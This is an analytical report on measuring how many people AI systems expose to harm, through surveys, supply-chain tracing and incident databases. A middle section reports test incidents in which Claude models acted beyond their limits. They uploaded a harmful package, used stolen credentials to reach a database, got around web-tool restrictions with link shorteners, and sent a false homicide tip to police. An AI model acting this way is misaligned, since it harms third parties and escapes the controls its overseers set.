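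Most American teenagers use AI chatbots. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots* reports that 59% used ChatGPT and that 16% used chatbots several times a day or almost constantly. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* explains that Pew weighted the sample to represent teenagers who live with their parents. The results therefore do not cover teenagers in care or living alone, who may be more vulnerable than average.

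Heavy use isn't a good measure of vulnerability, because much of it may be homework. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. The share who also or only use it for something else could be more than one in ten, since a girl who checks her chemistry on Tuesday and asks about an eating disorder on Thursday would be counted among the nine in ten.

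### How well age prediction works

OpenAI tries to identify teenagers who don't state their real age. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that estimates whether someone is under 18 from how long their account has existed, when they are active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they gave. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, the account gets the safeguards for minors. Adults can have these removed by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. OpenAI's explanation gives no accuracy figure.

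The only public figure is second-hand, from The Decoder, which reports that the age-detection system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Out of 100 million minors a week, that is 12 million without the safeguards meant for them. Adults are also mistaken for minors, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes some who were put in teen mode and resented having to prove their age.

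The two errors can cancel out in a total. Suppose there are 100 million minors and 800 million adults, and the system misses 12% of the minors and puts 1.5% of the adults in teen mode. Each error affects 12 million people, so the number of accounts in teen mode is 100 million, the true number of minors, even though 12 million of those accounts belong to adults. A system can therefore be accurate enough for an exposure estimate but not accurate enough to protect individuals.

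The average error rate also doesn't show which minors the system misses. If three-quarters of minors enter their real age, the system doesn't have to predict it, so all of the 12% would come from the remaining quarter. The system would then be missing almost half of the teenagers who claimed to be adults. A test for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* suggests that the rate in this group could be even higher. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after the tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

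The test used only a handful of artificial accounts, so it can't establish an error rate. Real teenagers leave months of evidence, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that predictions can change over time. But the test shows that a plain statement of age was not enough, which is hard to defend in a system that is supposed to choose the safer option when in doubt.

The same assessment shows the weakness of relying on groups alone. OpenAI can notify parents when a teenager's conversations suggest serious danger. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents received no alerts. Parents were alerted only about accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Geo News reports that OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that much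 of the testing may have finished too early. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough but parents still received no timely alert. If the testers are right, the system correctly identified the group but detected the state too slowly to help a teenager whose crisis began that day.

### Asking people about people they know

Outsiders can't run a classifier on private conversations, and people in a crisis may not answer surveys. The network scale-up method avoids both problems by asking ordinary people how many of their acquaintances have a certain trait. *Using Social Networks to Estimate the Number of COVID-19 Cases* recounts that researchers first used the method to estimate deaths in the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. They have since applied it to drug use, HIV and suicide attempts.

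The method assumes that people's acquaintances, taken together, resemble the whole population. *Improving the Network Scale-Up Estimator* writes this as

*m* ÷ *c* = *e* ÷ *t*

where *m* is the number of people a respondent knows in the hidden group, *c* is the number of people the respondent knows altogether, *e* is the size of the hidden group and *t* is the size of the population. Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers also ask about groups whose size is public. Someone who knows four people from groups that make up 2% of the population probably knows about 200 people in total. If 1,000 such respondents report 50 people with the hidden trait between them, the estimate is 50 in 200,000, or one in 4,000.

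In 2025, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used a simple version of this method to estimate how often people become psychotic in connection with chatbots. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, without revealing the subject beforehand, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to take part. The survey asked 4,156 respondents whether they, their relatives, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends had shown signs of "AI psychosis". 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, which makes 150 close contacts each and 623,400 in total. That is about one case in 8,000 people, which he rounded to one in 10,000 a year.

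Readers described 66 cases clearly enough for him to classify. Six did not seem psychotic, and the other 60 fell into four groups:

| Condition of the person | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already psychotic before using the chatbot | 19 |
| Not previously psychotic, but with a major risk factor such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and now has odd beliefs without being clearly psychotic | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and now fully psychotic | 6 |

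If only the last group counts, the rate falls to about one in 100,000 a year. That estimate is based on six people, so even with no other source of error, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 50,000 to one in 280,000. In a population of a billion, the broad definition would mean 100,000 cases a year and the narrow one 10,000.

Alexander tested the method on traits with known frequencies. Respondents' answers implied that 1.2% of their contacts were named Michael (the true figure for Americans is 1.3%) and that 0.3% had an identical twin (the true figure is 0.4%). This is good evidence that 150 contacts per person is about right, but weak evidence that the method works for psychosis, because people who know a friend's name may not know about the friend's delusions.

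Transmission error occurs when people don't know that an acquaintance has the trait, and *τ* is the share of acquaintances who do know. If only half of a sufferer's acquaintances know, the true rate is twice the estimate. According to *Estimating population size using the network scale up method* (2013), correcting for transmission error is extremely important when it is present, but the survey answers contain little information about it. Researchers therefore need outside evidence, such as the interviews with members of the hidden group that *Thirty Years of The Network Scale up Method* (2020) mentions. Nobody has done such interviews with people whose psychosis involves a chatbot.

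Alexander suspects that the condition is most likely in people for whom a chatbot replaces most human company, since nobody is around to question a strange idea. This would bias the estimate downward, as transmission error also does, because such people have few friends who could report them in a survey. If they have half as many close contacts as average, the method will find half as many of them.

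Other biases could push the estimate up or down. Blog readers use AI more than most people, and are also richer, better educated and better informed about how it works. A reader who has seen news stories about AI psychosis may apply the term to a friend whose illness had nothing to do with AI. Alexander also treated the cases as one year's worth because chatbots had been popular for about that long. ChatGPT had been public for nearly three years, and if the cases had accumulated evenly since its release, the yearly rate would be about a third of his figure. He reasonably offers the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, in the absence of any other attempt.

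OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is about one in 1,400 users in a week, far more than Alexander's one in 10,000 people in a year. The two figures don't conflict, because OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania from any cause, while Alexander asked about cases that friends had noticed and connected with AI. The gap doesn't show how many of OpenAI's cases a chatbot caused, because the populations, periods and definitions all differ.

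### The privacy objection

To count users in crisis from their conversations, a provider has to infer something about their mental health that they may have told nobody else. It must also examine all its users, or a sample of them, to find the few in crisis. The resulting labels are sensitive and could leak, reach a court or influence how the company treats someone. Even at a specificity of 99.9%, a search of 1.2 billion users would falsely label about 1.2 million of them as in crisis. If users know that the company is looking, those with the most to hide may stop confiding in the chatbot, which would lower the count without making anyone safer.

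Human review makes the intrusion more obvious. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it must review, and a woman who felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. But the company can't learn how often its classifier is wrong without some human checking.

Not looking for signs of vulnerability also has drawbacks. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI did not see the scale of disturbing conversations because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress. This left users just as vulnerable and gave the company less reason to fix the model.

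Providers can also reply that they already make these inferences to respond safely. OpenAI's system writes short "safety summaries" about earlier warning signs, which OpenAI says it keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. If a system has already flagged a conversation, counting it in a weekly total reveals almost nothing more. This is a good defence of the count, but the original inference still has to be justified by its benefit to the user.

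A provider can estimate a total without keeping an accurate record of any individual. It could reverse each label at random with a probability of 25% before storing it, a technique called randomised response. Someone whose stored label was "in crisis" would have less than a 1% chance of having been flagged by the classifier. But the provider knows how often it reversed the labels, so it can estimate the total flagged with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using 75% for both sensitivity and specificity. With 900 million users, the random reversals would shift a share of 0.15% by no more than about 0.006 percentage points. The provider would still have to correct for the classifier's own mistakes.

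Small deployers can't use this protection. For a university with 20,000 students, the same noise would be about 1.2 percentage points either way, too large to detect a true share of 0.15%, or 30 students. An anonymous survey would intrude less than a search of students' chats. So would a network survey that asked for no names, although it would still collect information about people who had not agreed to take part.

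OpenAI's rate of 0.15% may not apply to children, but if it did, about one pupil in a school with 800 pupils would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Even an accurate total could identify someone when the number is that small. The chance that at least one pupil showed such signs would be 1 − 0.9985⁸⁰⁰, or about 70%. The school can decide that its assistant should respond to any mention of suicide with a helpline number and the name of the school counsellor without a more exact figure or a search of its pupils' chats.

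## Downstream systems: products and services that depend on a model

A school with 800 pupils probably buys an AI assistant from an education software company rather than running its own model. The company's product sends each pupil's question to a model provider and shows the answer under the company's own brand. If the model develops a fault, pupils at hundreds of other schools may get the same bad answers, and so may the customers of a bank whose software uses the same model. To count these people, an analyst has to trace the model through each downstream system to the people it serves.

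### Who can see each link

The provider runs the model and lets other companies' software send it requests through a developer interface, often called an API. When a pupil types a question, the education company's software adds its own instructions, sends the text through the interface and displays the reply. The company pays the provider for the tokens the model processes, and the school pays the company for the product. Each party knows its neighbours in this chain but little about anyone further away:

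| Party | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Which companies send requests, how many, and to which model version | How many schools or pupils are behind the requests |
| Education company | Which schools and pupil accounts use its product, and which model it calls | Which models its own suppliers use |
| School | Which pupils use the assistant | Which model answers them, and when it changes |
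| Pupil | What the assistant answered | Which company's model wrote the answer |

The provider can't work out the number of pupils from the number of requests. The education company could give each pupil a random code and attach it to all of that pupil's requests. The provider could then count pupils without learning who they are, although it would count a pupil twice if they used two companies' products.

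A school knows who its pupils are but may not know which AI models they are exposed to. Its plagiarism checker, attendance software and service for translating letters to parents could each contain a model, and a supplier can switch to a cheaper one without any visible change. If a provider announces that one version of its model gave bad answers for three days, the school can't tell whether its pupils saw any of them until every supplier has checked. Contracts that require suppliers to name their models and report changes could shorten the wait.

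With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the provider doesn't see the requests at all.

### Traffic and software records

Outsiders have to estimate how widely a model is used from indirect evidence, such as interface traffic. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, uses historical figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. The figures cover the ten open models that processed the most tokens each month. They are evidence of actual use, but token counts are a poor guide to the number of people. A coding agent that processes five million tokens a day for one programmer produces as much traffic as 5,000 pupils who each use 1,000 tokens a day. The figures also miss developers who go straight to a provider or run a model on their own machines.

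Software dependency records are a second kind of evidence. Most programs list the packages they need, which are bundles of reusable code written by other people. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) traced these links for 52 open-source language-model projects. The study extracted the Python packages from each project's code, then looked up the packages' versions and known security flaws in two databases, Libraries.io and Snyk. It included Python's built-in libraries, which have also had flaws despite their wide use.

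That study shows what the models' software depends on. To estimate exposure, an analyst needs to know which products depend on the models, and can search the same kind of list in reverse for programs that include a provider's package. The main error is that the code of most commercial products is private, so the search finds mainly open-source software. It can also miss indirect links. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) cites a large study of NPM, a collection of JavaScript packages, by Liu and colleagues, which showed how flaws spread through packages that other packages need. If 40 products list a faulty package and another 300 use software that contains it, a search for direct links finds only 40 of the 340. A program that lists a provider's package may also never call the model, or may have no users.

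### Downloads and derived versions

Use of open-weight models is easier to track, because most developers download them from one website, Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* followed about 1,500 open language models there and counted over three billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. That is more than one download for every three people in the world, so the count is probably much higher than the number of people who downloaded a model.

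Download counts record file transfers, so they are a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. Software teams often run automatic tests that download a fresh copy each time. A team that runs such a test 200 times a day generates 6,000 downloads in a month, perhaps for a product it never releases. A hospital group might download the same model once, copy it to twelve hospitals and let 9,000 staff use it. The counter would show 6,001 downloads for twelve working installations and 9,000 users, and it would leave out the hospitals' patients.

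Better records solve only part of this problem. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download history, which goes back to June 2020, excludes duplicates and is more precise than the public counts. Removing duplicates reduces the overcount from the test team's 6,000 downloads, but Hugging Face's records still cannot reveal the other eleven hospitals.

Developers also adapt open-weight models by training them further on their own data, and many upload the result as a new model. The new version may inherit a fault from its parent, so a count of the parent's downloads alone would be too low. *The ATOM Report* finds derived versions through a tag on Hugging Face that names the parent model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses public data on two million models, including their tags and download counts. Missing tags are the main source of error,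 because a derived version without one looks unrelated to its parent. Versions that companies keep private don't appear at all. Creation dates are also unreliable for older models, because Hugging Face gave them all the same one. Even a complete list of derived versions would not show which ones still have the fault, since further training can remove it or make it worse.

### Scans for model servers

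Researchers can also scan for computers that run these models by sending a short message to many internet addresses and recording which ones reply. Ollama, a popular program for running models, normally answers only requests from its own machine, but a careless setup can open it to the whole internet, where a scan can find it.

*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) scanned gateway devices, such as the routers that connect a home or office to the internet, and confirmed one exposed Ollama server. Other software might use the same channel as Ollama, so the researchers counted a device that replied on it only if they also had evidence that the program was Ollama and that a model was present. They warn that the result doesn't mean exposed servers are rare, because few people run a language model on a router. They expect to find more on ordinary computers and on the older IPv4 network.

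A scan is biased toward servers that have been left open, and even a larger scan would miss a bank or hospital that protects its server properly. An open server could belong to a hobbyist or to a clinic with thousands of patients, and the scan would get the same reply from either.

### When many services depend on one model

Services that share a model tend to fail together, and they all lose access at once if the model becomes unavailable. In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest Claude models over cybersecurity concerns. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes the end of the ban, which had lasted weeks. A product that relied on one of those versions would have had to find a replacement. Counting the people affected would have required user numbers from every such product.

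A deployer might hope to limit this risk by choosing products that run on different models. That protects against an outage at one provider, but it protects less well against wrong answers if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of one model fail together. Researchers gave AI agents 50 forecasting questions and compared their errors. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the errors of agents that ran on the same model had a correlation, *ρ*, of 0.679. The number of independent forecasters to which *N* such agents are equivalent is

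*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

For ten agents, this is 10 ÷ 7.1, or about 1.4. Ten agents betting together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent working alone (70.2%).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from different companies and found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These are higher than the correlations the first study found between copies of the same model, probably because the two studies define an error differently. The first marked each answer right or wrong. The second subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the predicted probability, and by that measure even faultless forecasters can have correlated errors. For example, if two people give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, they are both off by 0.5 in the same direction every time, so their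 errors have a correlation of 1.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement the analyst would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are compared. The figures of 0.74 to 0.82 are therefore good evidence that the three models err in the same direction, but they overstate how far the models share avoidable faults. A deployer shouldn't treat two suppliers as independent, or as interchangeable, until it has compared their errors on its own task.

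Shared faults also change the number of distinct people a failure harms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Bommasani and colleagues on how systems with shared components repeatedly exclude the same individuals. Suppose 1,000 people apply to three employers, and each employer's screening software wrongly rejects 100 of them. If the errors are independent, about 271 people are wrongly rejected at least once, and about one is wrongly rejected by all three employers. If the employers use the same model and it makes the same errors, all three wrongly reject the same 100 people. Both cases expose all 1,000 applicants and produce 300 wrongful rejections, but the shared model harms fewer people and excludes each of them from all three jobs.

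### A harmful package on 15 systems

Providers rarely publish how far a fault has spread through the software supply chain. Anthropic (2026) is an exception. It reports that, during a security test that a setup mistake had left connected to the internet, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

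A count of fifteen installations is more useful than a download figure, but it isn't a count of people or even of organisations. Some systems automatically install new packages to check them for malicious code, and one company may run several such systems. The people most likely to be affected are those with records in the database, who may not have used any of the fifteen installations. An investigator would need the security company's help to count these people.

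### Outside systems on which agents act

An AI agent that can browse the web may fill in forms, send messages or change records on systems whose owners are not customers of the provider and may never have heard of it. These owners won't appear in traffic figures, dependency lists or download counts. They and the people who rely on their services are third parties.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is one of the fullest accounts of such cases. It describes four kinds of action: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to avoid a limit on the model's web tool. The company considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4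 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it reviewed or in what share of runs the behaviour occurred. Anthropic's report therefore shows that outside systems were exposed, but not how often.

Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models did. The review began in July 2026 with cybersecurity tests and later expanded to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In an earlier search, software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude examined the 9.2 million it flagged. An agent's transcript can contain the address of every site it contacted, so an affected organisation is easier to identify than someone who acted on a chatbot's bad advice. Anthropic says it notified each government agency involved. The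 operator of one link-shortening service contacted Anthropic instead.

A search of this kind can still miss whole groups of transcripts. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it believed might involve internet access. It discovered others that did only in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation. The missed transcripts included a break-in from January.

The best-known case in the October report concerns a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. On 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing a test in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam and never forwarded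 to police. The department did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted it, which happened on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

Claude models also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, none of which officials had processed, as Stan reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the first to May and the other 19 to August. In each case, weeks or months passed before the provider found the event or told the organisation affected:

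| Event | When it happened | Found or reported | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during a security test | January | Found in August | Six to eight months |
| First visa application | May | Officials told in early October | Four to five months |
| False murder tip | 18 July | Police told on 7 October | 81 days |
| Nineteen visa applications | August | Officials told in early October | One to two months |

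Few people were probably exposed in the Philadelphia case: the victim's family, the investigators and anyone they might have suspected because of the tip. A spam label protected them, and Anthropic's warning came 81 days too late to help. White House officials have since said that AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents, but a company can do that only after it notices the incident.

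In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Like OpenAI's error rates on difficult conversations, this rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the testers had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. It also doesn't measure how many people each run affected.

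A deployer can more accurately estimate how many people its own agents' failures could affect by recording every outside system the agents contact and separating the sites they only read from those where they submitted or changed something. If an agent reads 4,000 websites in a month and sends forms to 30, those 30 are the ones to check first.

### From dependants to people

To turn a list of downstream systems into a number of distinct people, an analyst can work through five steps:

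1. Define the fault, the model version and the dates.
2. List the products that used that version on those dates. The provider can name its direct customers, and each of them can name the organisations it supplies. Merge entries that refer to the same organisation.
3. Count people only at the last link, where someone has records of individuals. The education company's total already includes each school's pupils, so adding the two would count every pupil twice.
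4. Match customer or pupil numbers to remove anyone who appears under more than one product. If matching is impossible, give a range from the largest single count to the sum of all the counts.
5. Add third parties, including people who rely on outside systems that an agent changed, and remove anyone already on the list.

Suppose three products in a school district with 8,000 pupils relied on a faulty model. During the fault, 6,000 pupils used a homework assistant, 4,500 submitted work to an essay checker, and 2,000 parents received letters produced by a translation service. These figures add up to 12,500. If the district matches pupil ID numbers and finds that 3,500 pupils used both the assistant and the checker, the exposed population is 7,000 pupils and 2,000 parents, or 9,000 people. Without the ID numbers, the district would know only that between 6,000 and 8,000 pupils were exposed,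 because 6,000 used the assistant and the district has 8,000 in total.

A provider with 50,000 business customers can't ask every one how many users it has, but it could count the users of the 20 largest products in full and take a random sample of the rest. If the large products have 30 million users and 500 sampled companies report an average of 400 each, the smaller products add about 20 million, for a total of 50 million before the provider removes people counted more than once. A single product with 200,000 users would double the sample's average, so the provider should move any product that could be that popular into the group it counts in full.

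## Incident databases: what recorded harm says about exposure

Incident databases record harm that somebody noticed and reported, whereas user logs and supplier lists help identify the people a system could reach. The databases are the main public record of harm from AI failures, but they leave out everyone a system could have harmed but didn't. Without an estimate of exposure, their rising totals can't show that AI is becoming more dangerous, though people often cite them as evidence of this.

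### How the two main databases work

Anyone can report an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors group reports of the same event as one incident. When the database held 1,460 incidents, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors.

With so few contributors, one person's interests can change what the database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local news. In the previous three months, Atherton had searched news sources across the Balkans for incidents that the database had missed. Incidents can also be added years after they happen, and one of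 the 148 is an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automatically records AI incidents reported in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated events. They also summarise and label the events, and compare each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to catch duplicates. An article that appears more than four days after the event will probably become a separate entry.

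| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Submitted reports, mostly news articles | Automated news feed |
| Selection | Human editors | Language models |
| Contents | Alleged harms and near-harms | Incidents and hazards |
| Latest size | Numbering past 1,780 | About 19,700 entries |
| People affected | Names or descriptions, sometimes a number in the text | Categories such as "workers" or "women" |

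The AIID's numbering comes from the AI Incident Database's page *Large language model developers*, which includes Incident 1783. The OECD's total rose from about 18,100 in early October 2026 to 19,672 in early December, so its monitor has been adding roughly 25 entries a day.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is ten times as large partly because it includes hazards as well as actual harm, and sometimes lists the same event more than once. At an earlier count, 5,312 of its 14,530 entries were hazards. In early October, it had two entries for one deepfake video of an Indian actress, and overlapping entries for a series of attacks on South Korean banks. It also listed a speech in which the head of the investment company SoftBank warned that AI could become very dangerous. Although nobody had died, that entry lists the general public as the affected group and death as the type of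 harm.

### One entry, one person or millions

Neither database routinely records how many people an incident affected. Atherton's list counts each of these three cases as one incident. Scammers deceived a mother near San Francisco with a copy of her daughter's voice. Automated moderation on the chat service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Google's earthquake alert system reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the shaking in Turkey in 2023.

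The OECD's labels also don't show how many people were affected. When hackers who used AI stole the details of 146 housing loan agents from the lender Hyundai Capital, the monitor listed the affected group as "workers". An analyst can get the number from the summary in this case, but many news reports don't give one.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to add more categories to the AIID's entries, including the severity of the harm. Severity helps to distinguish a fake advertisement from a death, but the entries still count incidents rather than people.

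### Three reasons for a rising count

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for 2025 had passed the total for 2024 by October. Any such count is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Recorded incidents could triple in a year even as the systems became safer to use. This would happen if use doubled, each use became 25% less likely to cause harm, and journalists became twice as likely to report the harm that did occur, since 2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3.

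Incident databases probably record only a small share of the harms AI systems cause. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. A database then has to find the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the remaining harms were lost at each of these six steps, the database would contain one in 64. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American teenager can pass every step in a day. Harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press may never be detected, because the people refused credit never learn why.

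*Whose Risks Count?* warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. In its data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Google's parent, Alphabet. OpenAI has over a billion users and constant press attention, so it would probably rank near the top even if its models were safer than average.

The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly divides coverage into 14 themes and tracks how attention shifts between them. Dividing by news coverage adjusts for journalists writing more about AI than they used to, but it doesn't measure exposure. A month of product launches would lower the share of stories about harm without making anyone safer.

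### Separate trends for harm and exposure

A classification framework proposed in 2026 for AI incident monitoring estimates harm and exposure separately, then compares how fast each is changing.

The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts. For voice-clone fraud, the question is how many US adults (the subject) who receive calls or voice messages from unknown parties (the opportunity for harm) lose money to a scam that uses an AI copy of a trusted person's voice (the event) in a calendar year (the period). The subject and the opportunity for harm define the exposure. A narrower definition makes the answer more useful but the data harder to find.

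The analyst then looks for evidence in three tiers. Tier 1 is direct data from an authoritative source, such as legally required crash reports. Tier 2 is an estimate from related figures, such as surveys or fraud complaints. Tier 3 is expert judgement. If the evidence is too weak to show even a trend, the analyst is supposed to abstain.

This process uses incident databases to set a minimum for harm. A language model reads every entry, decides whether the subject and the event match the question, and extracts the lowest and highest number of harms that the text supports. If either period has fewer than three full matches, the database can't be used to establish a trend. In a test on two questions, the model agreed with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another, but each question had only three or four raters and the model was run only once.

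With harm *H* and exposure *E* in two periods, the change in harm per unit of exposure is

(*H*₂ ÷ *H*₁) ÷ (*E*₂ ÷ *E*₁)

The directions of this ratio and of exposure itself give four possible trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

The names can mislead. If exposure triples while harm per exposure halves, the trajectory is "mitigating", but total harm has risen by 50%.

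The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true figure has a 95% chance of being between half and twice the estimate. A computer draws thousands of random values from these ranges and counts how often each trajectory results. When the direction of either trend is in doubt, it then moves weight to a fifth category, "unclassifiable". For example, if exposure rises in 51% of the draws and falls in 49%, nearly all the weight goes to "unclassifiable".

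Trends in an incident database are more reliable than its totals as long as the share of harms it records stays constant. If it records 1% of harms each year, its count will double when harm doubles. But the count will also double if harm stays constant and the share recorded rises from 1% to 2%, which a viral story or a new contributor can easily cause.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) sorts harms into six phases, including "endemic and unmitigated", in which incidents settle at a persistently high rate after adjusting for exposure. To place a harm in that phase, an analyst has to know how high the rate is. To assign one of the four trajectories, an analyst needs to know only the rate's direction, which is more realistic with present data.

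### The self-harm estimate

The framework's most ambitious case concerns chatbots and self-harm. The researchers estimate that exposure rose from 4 million to 12 million conversations, and harm from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per exposure therefore fell about 44%, from 0.6 to 0.33. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%.

That weight leaves 41.4% for the other outcomes, but the inputs are less precise than the decimal place suggests. The exposure estimate applies OpenAI's figure for the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, 0.15%, to both periods, so estimated exposure grows at the same rate as use. The estimate would be the same even if people in crisis had taken up chatbots faster than everyone else or had begun to avoid them.

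The harm estimate uses failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations, which don't represent ordinary use. If harm is calculated as exposure multiplied by a failure rate, then harm divided by exposure is just the failure rate. The 44% fall is therefore the fall in the failure rate, from 60% to 33%, and would be the same at any level of exposure. OpenAI also reported fewer inadequate responses in real conversations, which supports the direction of the result, but this evidence comes from the company too.

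The incident database adds little independent evidence because much of its count of recorded harms comes from one company statement. The date on that single entry can therefore determine the trend.

Another version of the analysis came to the opposite conclusion. It used surveys to estimate exposure, treated OECD entries as a minimum count of harm, and classified self-harm as "escalating". Newer models plausibly handle these conversations better, but the 44% estimate is too fragile to use in a decision about safeguards. Neither version can establish how many people came to harm.

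### Attacks and scams

Deliberate harms are even harder to measure, because the people who know how many attempts were made are the criminals who made them. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees, the AIID had one full match in the first year and two in the second. This was too few, so the researchers turned to breach reports from the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Hundreds of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, and none of the figures separated attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't.

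The right measure of exposure would have been the number of attacks, including those that failed or went undetected. The researchers could estimate only the number of firms that attackers might target, between 1,500 and 2,500. They could not tell from this whether each firm faced ten attacks a year or ten thousand, so they did not estimate exposure.

Investment scams that use deepfakes are better recorded. Americans filed about 48,000 investment fraud complaints with the FBI in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, though victims may not know that a video was fake. Older surveys suggest that about one fraud victim in twenty complains to a government body or consumer organisation. If so, the true totals would be about twenty times higher. The AIID's 21 matching incidents for 2025 implied anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims.

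Harm was probably rising, but so was the number of scam attempts, and the researchers couldn't tell which was rising faster, so they labeled the case "unclassifiable". In another version, they had used all American adults with internet or phone access as the exposed population. That number hardly changes from year to year, so they labeled the same scams "escalating" because harm had increased.

The case of voice-clone fraud has this weakness. Its exposure estimate is 257 million, the number of American adults reachable by phone. Almost every adult has had a phone for more than a decade, so the estimate would stay flat however many cloned calls criminals made. The "escalating" result therefore comes entirely from the harm data, in which AIID matches rose from 11 in 2022–2023 to 101 in 2024–2025. Voice cloning has become cheap and the fraud probably has grown, but the calculation can't show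 whether the scams became more convincing or the calls more numerous. The remedies differ, since banks could add identity checks to counter more convincing scams, while phone companies could block calls if there are more of them.

### Driverless cars

Incident rates for driverless cars have a much better denominator, which is miles driven. Miles are well defined, the cars record them automatically, and a car that travels twice as far has roughly twice as many chances of hitting someone.

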